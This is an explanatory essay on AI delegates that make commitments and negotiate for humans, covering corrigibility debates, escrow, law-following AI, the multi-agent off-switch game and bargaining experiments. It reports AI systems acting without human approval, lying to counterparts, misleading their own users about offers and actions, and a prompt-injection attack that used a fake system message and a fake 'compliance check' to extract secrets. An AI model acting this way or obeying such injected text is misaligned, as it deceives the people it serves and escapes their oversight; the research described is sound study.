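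If the contract allowed any change that all the parties approve, each partner could withhold approval until it received most of the 5 units of gain, and the bargaining problem would return.

### Actions outside the software's reach

The Airlock controls the agent inside it and the things in its custody. It cannot stop the agency's employees from making a private deal with a hotel, or the consulate from losing the passport. If the agent's model runs on another company's servers, that company also sees whatever the agent sees.

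The three principals could put all 90 units under software control, and none of them could then take the money back. A principal could still secretly use other resources to help a competitor of the project. The principals would have to rely on inspections and courts to deal with that.

### Who answers for an AI's agreement

As of 2026, the legal standing of agreements made by AI agents is unsettled. Ciliberto and colleagues, citing the United Nations body for international trade law, note that the law does not generally recognise an AI agent as a person liable for a breach. The people or companies behind the agent may still be liable. Ciliberto and colleagues add that giving an agent legal duties would not by itself make it care about breaking them.

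The principal's liability may be enough to deter an aligned delegate from breaching a contract, because the delegate serves the principal's interests and a court could make the principal pay. But the principal could argue that its delegate had no authority to sign, or that the delegate made an obvious mistake, as GPT-4.1 did when it misjudged its need for help. The parties might also disagree about whether their conversation or the resulting code is the real contract. If software has already moved the money, a court might order someone to return it.

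Principals can reduce these risks by signing an ordinary contract themselves before their delegates begin. It could state what each delegate may agree to, which version of the terms prevails and who pays if the software fails. The delegates could then settle routine matters quickly, while the humans remained responsible for the agreement that made those decisions binding.

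## Commitments when a human can overrule the AI

A principal who signs a contract usually stays in charge of the delegate that carries it out. Many AI safety researchers want delegates to be corrigible, so that people can overrule them or shut them down in case training has left hidden faults. But this control also lets a principal stop a delegate from keeping its promises.

### Dai's argument

Dai put this problem to Christiano as a question about whether corrigibility is compatible with the better cooperation that AI might bring. The argument has four steps:

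1. The principal of a corrigible delegate can overrule it at any time, including after it has made a promise.
2. The delegate will therefore keep its promise only as long as its principal lets it, so the promise is worth no more than the principal's own.
3. Other delegates may be able to read its code, but they will find only that it obeys its principal. Transparency between delegates therefore creates no trust beyond what the humans already have in each other.
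4. An unaligned AI has no principal who could overrule it. If other AIs can tell from its code that it will keep a promise, they have no human to worry about.

FairBot, the program that cooperates only if it can prove its opponent will cooperate, illustrates the third step. If the opponent's code contains a rule to obey any order from its principal, FairBot cannot prove this, because the code does not determine what the principal will order. FairBot therefore defects, even if the principal would never have interfered.

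Partners who don't need certainty can still cooperate with a corrigible delegate if they trust its principal enough. Suppose the three principals agree to invest in the common project, but each has a probability *r* of ordering its delegate to keep the 30 units instead. A principal whose delegate invests can expect 45 − 30*r* units, compared with 30 without an agreement. The agreement is therefore worth joining only if *r* is below one half. A principal who cares only about money would always give the order, because doing so gains 15 units.

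Transparency could still show that a delegate has no hidden aims and that nobody has already ordered it to cheat. Its partners would then have only the principal to worry about. The fourth step also assumes that AIs can read each other well enough to rely on what they find, but nobody can yet read large neural networks that well.

The short story *April 15, 2040* shows how an AI might have to give up some obedience to its user to be believed. A tax authority can no longer keep up with AI-assisted fraud, so it offers taxpayers an agreement. If they promise not to cheat, it will not prosecute past fraud and Congress will keep rates reasonable. The agreement takes effect if 90% of the taxpayers in each bracket sign. The narrator asks his AI assistant to sign and then help him cheat anyway. The assistant explains that it can sign only by committing never to break the agreement, even if he orders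 it to. The narrator then suggests switching to a different assistant, but that wouldn't work either, because the signature must come with a signed copy of this year's tax return.

Dai commented that even an assistant that starts out corrigible has to give up its corrigibility to make such an agreement. The story's author admitted being very nervous about making an exception to an assistant's corrigibility.

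### Binding the human first

Christiano replied that Dai had combined two separate problems: whether people can delegate effectively to an AI, and whether they can make binding commitments. If any mechanism can bind a human, that human can then delegate to a corrigible AI.

The fine in the common project leaves a principal with no reason to order its delegate to keep the money, so partners can trust the delegate even though it would obey such an order.

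Economists have had a similar argument about central banks. A government that promises low inflation may later be tempted to create more money, so many economists recommend handing the decision to an independent central bank under a contract. McCallum, in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), objected that such contracts "merely relocate" the problem, because a government that cannot commit itself to low inflation can also change the contract. Giordani and Spagnolo, in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, answered that delegation does help when political institutions make the contract hard to change.

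Partners must also be able to see what binds the principal. Katz (1991) found in *Game-Playing Agents* that, under certain conditions, a contract between a principal and its agent cannot serve as a commitment if outsiders cannot observe it. One condition is that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, which would be nearly true of a well-aligned delegate. Showing partners strict instructions therefore achieves little if the principal can secretly replace those instructions.

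Christiano's reply works when something outside the AI can bind the principal, such as a court that can seize a company's assets. When nothing can, as between rival governments with no court above them, it only moves the problem from the delegate to the human. Part of Dai's comparison also still holds, because if unaligned AIs could commit themselves just by revealing their code, they would save the cost of the courts, deposits and inspectors that humans need. Christiano accepts that an AI built to enforce a treaty between two parties could not be corrigible by either, and finds this a bit scary.

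### Escrow and very short commitments

*April 15, 2040* suggests two ways to make commitments while keeping the AI corrigible. The first is to lock resources in a simple device that nobody can reopen and that releases them only under certain conditions. For example, the three principals could each put 30 units in a device that sends all 90 to the project if every deposit arrives by Friday, and otherwise returns them. Each principal could still overrule its delegate about everything else.

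The device is incorrigible, but it is so simple that people can check everything it might do. Because it is so simple, it will send the money even if the principals discover on Thursday night that the project is a fraud. It also cannot stop a principal from spying, though it can hold a deposit that a spy would lose. A coalition that relied on many such deposits would have to lock up a lot of money that an unaligned AI could put to use. Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock is a more capable device of this kind, since it blocks any action that lacks a proof of compliance.

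The second suggestion is to make the AI incorrigible only for the moment it takes to complete a transaction. Suppose one delegate buys computing time from another. For a second or two, neither principal can interrupt, so the payment and the access codes are exchanged together or not at all. The principals then regain full control. A mistake has little time to grow, but a purchase made in error may still be hard to reverse.

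Principals can sometimes break a long agreement into many of these short ones. If each had 30 units to put into a common project, they could contribute in 30 instalments, each putting in one unit at the same moment and getting one and a half back. If one pulled out after ten instalments, they would all have 35 units, so nobody could exploit the others by leaving. But this works only if each instalment pays off at once. It would not help principals build a factory that is useless until it is finished, or enforce a promise about next year's behaviour.

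### Overrides that need everyone's consent

A reader of the story proposed keeping the AI corrigible but allowing an override only if every human party to the agreement consents. The reader argued that corrigibility matters mainly for correcting catastrophic errors. For example, if a delegate were about to send all 90 units to a fraudulent supplier, all three principals would want to stop it, and they could.

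The proposal works less well when a mistake hurts only one party. Suppose a delegate misreads its instructions and commits 30 units that its principal urgently needs elsewhere. Cancelling the investment would save that principal 40 units, but its two partners would lose 15 each, for a net gain of 10. Each partner will want at least 15 for its consent, and together they could hold out for nearly all of the 40. The principal would have to bargain, perhaps in an emergency, for permission to correct its own AI.

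Each additional party makes consent harder to get. Nobody could ask every taxpayer who signed the agreement in the story. A party that is unreachable or controlled by an unaligned AI could also block a correction that everyone else wants.

The parties could reduce this danger by letting each principal shut down its own delegate without permission. A delegate that has been shut down cannot break a promise not to do something, although its principal could replace it with one that would. But shutting it down could break a promise to act, such as delivering supplies every week.

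### Delegates that put the law first

Another reader suggested that an AI could be corrigible except when its principal orders it to break the law. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe argued for a related reason that AIs should obey the law, because lawless AIs undermine promises made before advanced AI exists about what people will do afterward.

In O'Keefe's example, two leading AI developers, X and Y, consider adopting common safety measures and splitting their profits, so that neither has to race the other. X worries that Y will build an AI agent designed to maximise the value of Y's shares. That agent could create a second agent that secretly earns money and mails cheques straight to Y's shareholders. The money would never pass through Y, so X would struggle to claim its share even if it found out. Y's agent might also corrupt the courts. X therefore has little reason to sign the agreement,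 even if Y's managers are sincere.

O'Keefe proposes that both companies agree to the following:

- All sufficiently advanced agents that they train, use or benefit from will follow the law.
- A neutral inspector, bound to secrecy, may check those agents and how the companies develop them.
- The companies will instruct their agents to treat the agreement as binding on them.
- Neither company will use AI against the other in a legal dispute unless both have equal access to it.
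- If a term is ambiguous, the reading that restricts the agents more will apply.

O'Keefe thinks this would give both sides much more assurance, though probably not complete assurance. The inspections are essential, because a principal who could secretly retrain a law-following agent could remove its respect for the law, and Dai's argument would apply again. The instruction to treat the agreement as binding also matters, because the law may not otherwise bind an AI to its company's contracts.

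*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) develops the general proposal for agents that are loyal to their principals but refuse to act illegally. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) identifies the proposal's central innovation as giving AI agents legal duties without the full rights of a legal person.

The case is strongest for governments. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that before giving AI agents government power, people must verify that the agents will obey the law even when instructed not to. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that immunity rules and the prospect of pardons already weaken legal penalties for officials. The threat of punishment would restrain an AI agent even less, because it would not fear prison or disgrace. Few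 workshop participants disputed this, though they disagreed about whether liability would be enough to restrain private companies.

*Treaty-Following AI* extends the idea to agreements between states. It describes "henchmen", AI agents that break a treaty whenever they judge that this would help their state, even without an order. Other states could not tell whether a violation was deliberate, so a government that intended to comply would struggle to prove it. The paper proposes an agent that follows its state's instructions unless they would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, the agent would find the relevant clauses, consider plausible readings, estimate the chance of a breach, and refuse if that chance exceeded a limit, which the treaty could set.

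A state could evade this by giving the forbidden task to agents in a department that the treaty does not cover. Its agents might also favour readings of the treaty that suit their own government, and their written reasoning may not reflect how they reached a decision. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests states could test the agents until all sides accept their interpretations, even if nobody can confirm how the agents arrive at them. The investigation of Claude Mythos 5 is a reason for caution about relying on such tests, because that model often gave the right answer about an attack and then attacked anyway.

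Domestic law has further weaknesses as a way to bind a principal. A government that can change the law can release its own agents from a promise. A private user might trick an agent into believing it is in a country with different laws, much as people now use a VPN to disguise their location. Designers must also decide how strictly an agent should obey the law. As O'Keefe and colleagues note, people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. Agents that followed every rule to the letter could apply some rules far more strictly than legislators intended.

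### When corrigible AIs stop waiting

Corrigibility can hinder cooperation, but a lack of cooperation can also undermine corrigibility. Researchers study this with the off-switch game, introduced in 2017. An AI can act at once, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. Suppose it thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8. Acting is worth 1 on average. If the AI waits, a perfectly rational human will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 5. The AI waits because it is unsure what the human wants and expects the human to choose well. In this game, an AI counts as corrigible if waiting is at least as good for it as acting or switching off.

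Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, extended the game to two agents. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, then asked whether AIs that are each corrigible alone stay corrigible together. In their example, two nations have AI systems that detect a threat to the world's undersea cables. The payoffs, with the first nation's listed first, are:

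| | Second AI acts | Second AI waits | Second AI switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| First AI waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| First AI switches off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If the second AI is off, the first gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it waits. The same is true of the second AI, so each is corrigible when it runs alone. If both are running and both wait, their governments can coordinate and each side gets 6. But if one AI expects the other to act, it gets 3 by acting too and only 2 by waiting. So both acting is also an equilibrium, in which each side gets 3 and neither AI has human approval.

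With these payoffs, an AI should act only if it thinks the other AI is more than two-thirds likely to act. Waiting is therefore fairly safe unless designers make very pessimistic assumptions about their rivals, which Agrawal and colleagues expect they might do. Neither nation gains by acting if the other waits, so they could reach the better outcome without a fine if each could verify that the other's AI will wait. In this case, proof that an AI is corrigible would make its owner easier to trust.

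The problem can arise even when the AIs and the human all receive the same payoff. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the human sometimes makes mistakes, so an AI that is confident enough prefers to act. In one version of their model, an AI waits if it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. If the values of the AIs' actions add together, each AI's decision is independent of the others', so any number of AIs that would wait alone also wait together.

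Now suppose each AI expects its own action to be worth 0.4, and both acting brings a bonus of 0.15. Each would wait if alone. But if one expects the other to act, its own action adds 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55, which is above the limit, so it acts without approval. A small interaction between their actions is enough to make them collectively incorrigible. The model does not cover communication or learning over repeated encounters, either of which might help the AIs coordinate or make matters worse.

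### Being corrected and being believed

The common project gives a rough idea of how to weigh these two goods. Being believed raises what each principal ends with from 30 units to 45, a gain of 15. Suppose the only way to be believed is to use a delegate that nobody can correct. If the delegate controls only the 45 units, it would have to lose all of them a third of the time to cancel that gain. But if it controls 3,000 units, a 0.5% chance of losing them all cancels it.

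This favours making only narrow commitments binding and letting the principal keep control of everything else, as escrow and short transactions do. Current AI systems are not reliable enough for us to safely assume that a delegate with wide powers would fail only 0.5% of the time. But some of the most valuable agreements, such as a promise not to race to build more powerful AI, are hard to keep narrow because they cover much of what a principal does.

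A principal could also keep the power to overrule its delegate but face a penalty for using it. Some economists recommend this for central banks. If a government faces a penalty for dismissing its central banker, the banker can keep inflation low in normal times but will give way in a severe crisis. The UK Treasury has a similar power to instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in extreme economic circumstances.

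In the common project, the principals could charge a fee of 20 units for any override. A principal would then have no reason to override a delegate to gain 15 by cheating, but would still do so to prevent a loss of 100. The fee would not stop a principal who could gain 50 by cheating, and mistakes that caused losses smaller than 20 would go uncorrected. It would also discourage a principal from stopping a delegate that was harming someone outside the agreement. The principals could waive the fee in such cases, but someone would have to decide which cases qualify.

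## AI negotiators acting for different humans

Fines, escrow and fees for overrides can enforce an agreement, but the three principals first have to reach one. The common project gives them 45 units of gain to divide, and each wants more than a third. People usually settle such questions by negotiating, which is slow and sometimes fails even when everyone would gain from a deal. The principals could have their delegates negotiate for them.

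### From instructions to a deal

A negotiation between delegates might go like this:

1. Each delegate finds out what its principal wants. It reads any relevant documents, asks about whatever they leave unclear, and learns the worst terms its principal would accept.
2. The delegate estimates what the other parties want and searches for terms that everyone would prefer to no deal.
3. The delegates exchange offers, either directly or through a neutral mediator.
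4. When something important comes up and a delegate cannot confidently predict its principal's view, it stops to ask.
5. The delegate returns with the best terms it could get and explains what asking for more would risk. The principal approves or rejects them. For routine deals, the principal may instead authorise the delegate in advance to accept anything above a certain value.

Deciding when to consult the principal is difficult. A delegate that asks about everything saves its principal little time, but if it never asks, it may commit the principal to something they don't want.

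### Advantages over human bargaining

Speed matters most when there are many parties. Twenty principals form 190 pairs, and people could take months to explore what each pair might trade, while delegates could hold all 190 conversations at once. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) makes a similar point about purchasing, where firms could bargain with suppliers that do not justify a human negotiator's time. But a delegate's systematic errors would affect all those deals.

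Delegates can also consider more possible agreements than people can. A contract with ten issues and five options for each has almost ten million versions. Having several issues helps the parties because they can trade concessions. Suppose two principals disagree about when a project should pay out and where to build it. For the first principal, getting their way is worth 6 units on timing and 2 on location. For the second, it is worth 2 on timing and 6 on location. If they split the difference on both issues, each gains about 4. If each gives way on the issue they care less about, each gains 6.

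Finding this trade requires knowing both sides' priorities, but each side may hide its own for fear that the other will exploit them. A 2026 design therefore adds an AI mediator, which hears each party's private information, keeps it from the others, and proposes deals that all of them should like. Suppose a project that yields 135 units needs all three principals, who could earn 30, 40 and 50 elsewhere. If they tell the mediator these figures, it can calculate that 15 units remain after matching them, and might propose payments of 35, 45 and 55. The principals could use attestation to check which software the mediator runs. However, each could still gain by exaggerating its alternative, and economists have proved that in general no bargaining procedure can remove this incentive without losing some worthwhile deals.

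AI can mediate discussions as well as trades. The Habermas Machine, a system presented in 2024, drafts a statement that people with conflicting opinions might all endorse, then revises it using their criticism. Participants tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators. But members of a coalition usually have to give something up, which endorsing a statement doesn't require. In *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that assist human mediators. They warn that people's values change and that parties to a dispute may act in bad faith. Both make it harder for an AI to decide whose needs to put first.

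### A marketplace run by delegates

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether delegates could handle small trades from start to finish. In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each to spend in a week-long office market. Its model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their delegates should behave. The delegates then advertised goods and haggled over them in ordinary language. The employees could not intervene or be consulted.

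Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and belongings. In two, every delegate used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its delegates made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. On average, they rated the deals as fair to both sides, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

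The employees were willing to let delegates bind them, which is encouraging, but this was an easy test. The participants were volunteers and colleagues, and half the items sold for $12 or less. Each deal involved two people, who would have to face each other at work if one of them cheated. Members of a coalition, by contrast, might be rivals dividing something they all badly want.

### Creating value and claiming it

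Negotiators create value when they enlarge the total gain, and claim value when they get a bigger share of it. A coalition as a whole benefits only from creating value, but each member also has a reason to claim it.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025; published in PNAS in 2026) studied warmth and dominance in AI negotiators through a large competition. In it, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The researchers ran 180,098 negotiations, many of them over the price of a chair, a rental contract or a job offer. A language model rated each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning firmness and assertiveness.

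Warm negotiators created more value, earned more for themselves and left the other side more satisfied, mainly because they reached agreement more often. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm negotiators earned fewer points than cold ones and created no more value. Dominant negotiators got better terms when they reached a deal, but ended in deadlock more often. Participants chose their own instructions, so those who made their negotiators warm may also have written better instructions in other ways.

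MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes some of the entries. One, "The Art of the Deal", was instructed to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, and other negotiators routinely walked away from it. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much as possible, and it did well at both creating and claiming value. The overall winner, "NegoMate", prepared for each of its nearly 400 negotiations by working out its aims, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point.

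Warmth should help a coalition avoid deadlocks, since a single one can hurt every member. But in price negotiations, dominant negotiators claimed more value even when their deadlocks were counted. Each principal therefore has some reason to send a tougher delegate than the coalition would want, much as each has a reason to keep its 30 units rather than put them into the common project.

AI delegates can already match trained people at this kind of bargaining. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), business students negotiated with OpenAI's GPT-5 at the end of a university negotiation course. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the available gain across 68 deals in which they bargained only over the price of a property. In a job negotiation with seven issues, students who had just been coached on such cases took 53.8% across 40 deals, not significantly more than GPT-5's share.

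The researchers also measured joint gains in another job negotiation, where 23 pairs of students achieved 87% of the maximum on average and GPT-5 negotiating with a copy of itself achieved 96%. Newer models would probably do better. But copies of one model may understand each other unusually well, and the delegates in a coalition may be models from different companies.

### Bargaining in groups of three

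Experiments with three players come closer to a coalition. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a game in which each player starts with ten chips of each of two to four colours. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. The players take turns proposing swaps, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and each of the other two can accept or refuse.

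The researchers recruited 216 people to play in groups. They then replayed the same starting positions with groups of language models and with copies of a program written for this game. The program is Bayesian, meaning it updates its estimates of the other players' values each time someone accepts or refuses an offer.

Groups of the Bayesian program achieved 74% to 80% of the maximum joint gain. People and OpenAI's GPT-4o achieved 54% to 69%, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 42% to 45%. Both language models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. People tended to offer about as many chips as they requested, apparently out of a sense of fairness. The Bayesian program usually asked for more chips than it gave, and other players often refused, but it was better at finding valuable trades. A group can therefore gain a lot from good estimates of what its members value,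 even if each member bargains selfishly.

In the experiment that Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) describe in *Choose Your Agent*, people played a game of this kind with help from AI. The 243 participants played three games each in groups of three, with a different kind of help available in each game. They could also ignore the help and play by themselves. The same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, provided all three kinds:

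| Help available | What the AI does | Group's share of the maximum gain | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 54% (earlier groups) | 21% |
| Advisor | Suggests a move, which the player can change | 54% | 44% |
| Coach | Comments on the move the player has planned | 56% | 15% |
| Delegate | Makes the move, with no veto for the player | 62% | 19% |

Delegates proposed larger and less balanced swaps than people did, and these gave more to the players who accepted them. People with an advisor saw similar suggestions but sent them unchanged only 71% of the time. Even players who made all their own proposals seemed to benefit when their group had access to delegates, earning 22% more than the average player in groups without AI. Neither effect remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and the groups without AI came from a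 previous experiment. If the effects are real, people who insist on editing every offer give up part of the gain for themselves and their partners.

These games also leave out two of a coalition's main difficulties. Each swap involves only two players, so nobody needs the whole group's consent, and it takes place as soon as someone accepts it, so nobody can promise chips and then fail to deliver them. In the catering study by Sajja and colleagues, language models often broke contracts when they had the chance.

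### Learning what the principal wants

A delegate can only pursue wishes that it knows about. The interviews in Project Deal lasted less than ten minutes, and one delegate, which had judged its principal's taste well but did not know what he owned, bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had. Some employees had asked for hard bargaining, but Anthropic found that this had no statistically significant effect on prices once it accounted for these sellers' higher asking prices.

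Most experiments avoid this problem by giving each delegate its preferences as a list of numbers. Zhu, Cui and colleagues point out that real people often struggle to say how much they value one thing relative to another, and may refuse to trade some things, such as safety, for money.

People also change their minds. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as delegates in 1,435 simulated negotiations over matters such as refunds, medical bills and rent deposits. In some negotiations, the simulated principal tightened its limit partway through. Of the agreements reached after such a change, 15% were worse for the principal than the new limit allowed.

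If people have not yet decided what they want in the long run, their AI negotiators could not learn it through better interviews and would have to bargain for flexible influence, such as computing power or a right to renegotiate.

### Unequal delegates

In Project Deal's mixed markets, people with better delegates got better prices. Anthropic compared the prices of 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. A seller with Opus got $2.68 more for the same item than a seller with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so these differences are substantial. In one case, a broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

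The people who lost out did not seem to notice, and they rated the two models' deals almost identically for fairness. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's deals. Liu cites a second Anthropic trial, Project Swap, in which model quality again affected prices.

A price difference only moves money between coalition members, so it does not directly weaken the coalition against an outsider. But people represented by Haiku also made about two fewer deals each, which is a loss to the group if those deals would have benefited both sides. Members with weaker agents may also leave if they discover that their partners have been profiting from that weakness.

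The members could agree to use the same model, though they would then share its blind spots. They could also give weaker models more support. Zhu, Cui and colleagues built a program that makes a model keep track of what each side wants and plan each round before it writes a message. They then measured how much of the maximum joint gain each model achieved with a copy of itself:

| Model | Alone | With the planning program |
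|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96% | 97% |
| Grok 3 | 85% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 86% |

The program roughly halved the gap between the best and worst of these models. Without it, Claude Opus 4.5 did significantly worse than pairs of students, although it was the stronger model in Project Deal. But the program's extra planning led some models to make more arithmetic mistakes. In negotiations with several issues, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5's calculations fell from 80% to 57%.

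### Eagerness to agree

Training rewards language models for being agreeable, which may make them poor at refusing. In the chip game, they sometimes offered five chips for one, and they accepted most offers from each other. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-4o often gave away chips early that it needed for better trades later. This did little harm to any one player as long as all three were equally generous. The researchers never had language models play against the Bayesian program, but a generous model would probably do badly against it.

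More recent models usually refuse deals that are worse than walking away. Zhu, Cui and colleagues found that the models they tested avoided such deals 95% to 100% of the time. The smaller models in Liu's study were less reliable, and agreed to terms below the principal's limit in 1% to 26% of negotiations, depending on the model.

Besides checking whether the models stayed above the limit, Liu checked whether they got permission when they needed it and kept their principals' secrets. The models violated at least one of these three duties in 48% of the 13,755 agreements they reached. The best model succeeded without any violation in 75% of negotiations, compared with 92% for a simple set of rules that Liu wrote with some knowledge of how the test worked. Liu tested no leading commercial models and turned off extended reasoning where possible, so today's best delegates would probably do better.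 Still, a coalition that judged its delegates by how many deals they closed would miss most of these failures.

### Manipulation through messages

A delegate has to read what the other side writes, so the other side can influence it through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to an AI in text that it will read. One entry in the negotiation competition, "Inject+Voss", used what looked like a system message to ask its opponents to list three offers, from their opening offer to their final one, and to promise that Inject+Voss would not see the answers. Many opponents revealed their limits. Vaccaro and colleagues report that this negotiator was among the best at claiming value but in the bottom 12% for opponent satisfaction.

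In Liu's study, models followed instructions hidden in the other side's messages in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that contained them. One model received a fake "compliance check" and replied with its principal's passport number and home address. Even without being tricked, models revealed the worst terms their principal would accept in 2% to 80% of negotiations. Liu's rule-based delegate normally captured 70% of the available gain, but none when it added one sentence stating its limit. This is a worst case, because Liu programmed the other side to exploit a known limit fully, which current language models often fail to do.

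AI negotiators also lie. Zhu, Cui and colleagues measured lie rates of about 11% for Grok 4, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Many models lied more when price was the only issue. The rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 6% with several issues to 47% with one. A negotiator who can discuss only price has nothing to trade, and must persuade the other side with claims that are hard to check, such as having a better offer from someone else. Principals may therefore get more honest negotiations, as well as better trades, by settling several issues together.

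### Consulting the principal

A principal can reduce many of these risks by staying involved. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, measured the effects of user involvement in 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models. In some negotiations, one side's delegate could consult a user simulated by another language model. In the rest, the delegates had only a written description of what their users wanted.

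Delegates with a user to consult earned 13.7% more on average. They made more offers and conceded more slowly. A conversation with the user at the start, followed by replies with no content, produced about half the gain. Almost all of the improvement came from games about a price or the division of a fixed sum, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In two games where both sides can gain by trading goods they value differently, having a user made no significant difference.

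Delegates with a user also became less honest. The share that misled the other side or made promises outside the scope of the deal rose from 2.6% to 5.5%, and the share that presented a user's flexible wish as a fixed requirement rose from 3% to 17%. Overstating requirements would be especially harmful in a coalition, where the members' exaggerated demands can add up to more than a worthwhile project yields.

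Some delegates misled their own users too. They misreported offers, claimed to have taken actions they had not taken, or invented deadlines. This happened in 14.3% of negotiations with a user, ranging from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. It still happened in 8.6% of negotiations when the user only replied "I'll leave it to you". In one of these, the delegate told its user it would make a counteroffer, accepted the existing offer instead, and then blamed "the system". Pan and colleagues found this behaviour did not increase payoffs, so it looks more like error than strategy. Real users might catch some of these mistakes.

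Software can prevent a delegate from committing its principal to a deal without approval. When Liu tested this with one model, it prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements but did not stop the model from leaking secrets. Approval also doesn't protect a principal who is misinformed about the deal. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, one delegate reported an offer of $52 when the real one was $48, and a principal who believes such a report may approve a deal that was never offered. The software should therefore show the principal the other side's actual offer instead of relying on the delegate's account.

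## Rules that make honest bargaining pay

Software that shows a principal the real offer guards against errors by the principal's own delegate, but delegates may still mislead each other because they benefit from it. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people pursuing their own interests still produce a good result for the group. A coalition could adopt such rules for its members' delegates, and economists have worked out quite precisely how much these rules can achieve.

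### Why an obedient delegate exaggerates

The AI mediator in the previous section proposed payments of 35, 45 and 55 to three principals who could earn 30, 40 and 50 elsewhere. If the first principal's delegate falsely claims that its principal could earn 42, the mediator has only 3 of the project's 135 units left to share and proposes 43, 41 and 51. The first principal gains 8 units from the lie.

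This delegate is perfectly aligned, but so are the other two, and they can reason the same way. If each exaggerates by just 6 units, the project collapses.

### The revelation principle

Designers could try countless bargaining procedures, with sealed offers, deadlines, mediators or long conversations. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) avoids examining them one by one by using the revelation principle. By this principle, for any equilibrium of any bargaining game, there is a simpler procedure with the same outcomes, in which the parties confidentially tell a coordinator what the deal is worth to them and do best by telling the truth.

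In the proof, the coordinator works out what each party would have done in the original game, given the value it reported, and does that on the party's behalf. If a party could gain by lying to the coordinator, it could also have gained by playing differently in the original game, so the original game was not in equilibrium.

A seller would lose *c* by giving up an object, and a buyer would gain *v* by getting it. Each number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each party knows only their own. Both secretly name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium, the buyer offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.85 offers 0.65, a seller with a cost of 0.45 asks for 0.55, and they trade at 0.60.

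In the honest version, the parties report 0.85 and 0.45. The coordinator completes the trade if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4, at a price of (*v* + *c* + 0.5)/3. Here the price is again 0.60. Neither party gains by lying, because the coordinator has already shaded both offers.

The principle covers every procedure AI negotiators might use, however many messages they exchange. If no honest procedure can reach a result, rational negotiators cannot reach it by haggling either.

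### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can meet all four of these requirements:

- Honesty is each party's best policy if it expects the other to be honest.
- Each party, knowing its own value, expects to do at least as well by taking part as by staying out.
- No outsider adds money.
- The object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

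The theorem concerns one buyer, one seller and a single indivisible object. Each party's value for the object is private and independent of the other's, and can fall anywhere within a certain range. The two ranges overlap, so a trade may or may not be worthwhile. Both parties care only about their average gain, which is calculated by adding money and the object's value together.

The example with values between 0 and 1 shows why the requirements conflict. If one agent owned both sides, it would know both values and transfer the object whenever *v* exceeded *c*. Its average gain would be 1/6, counting the cases with no trade as zero.

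Two separate parties also have to be rewarded for honesty:

1. A buyer can always pretend to value the object less. To prevent this, the rules must make the buyer's expected gain rise with its value, at a rate equal to its chance of getting the object.
2. If every worthwhile trade takes place, a buyer with value *v* gets the object with probability *v*. Its expected gain must then be at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all possible buyers.
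3. By the same reasoning, the seller also needs an average gain of 1/6.
4. Together they need 1/3, but trade produces only 1/6.

The best available rule allows a trade only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4, which excludes the least valuable trades. Each party then needs an average reward of only 9/128. The two rewards add up to 9/64, which is exactly what the remaining trades produce. This total is about 84% of the maximum, and the game with secret prices already achieves it.

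The parties miss seven of every 16 worthwhile trades, but only those with the smallest gains. For instance, a buyer with a value of 0.55 offers 0.45, and a seller with a cost of 0.45 asks for 0.55. Each has shaded its price by 0.10, so they miss a trade worth 0.10.
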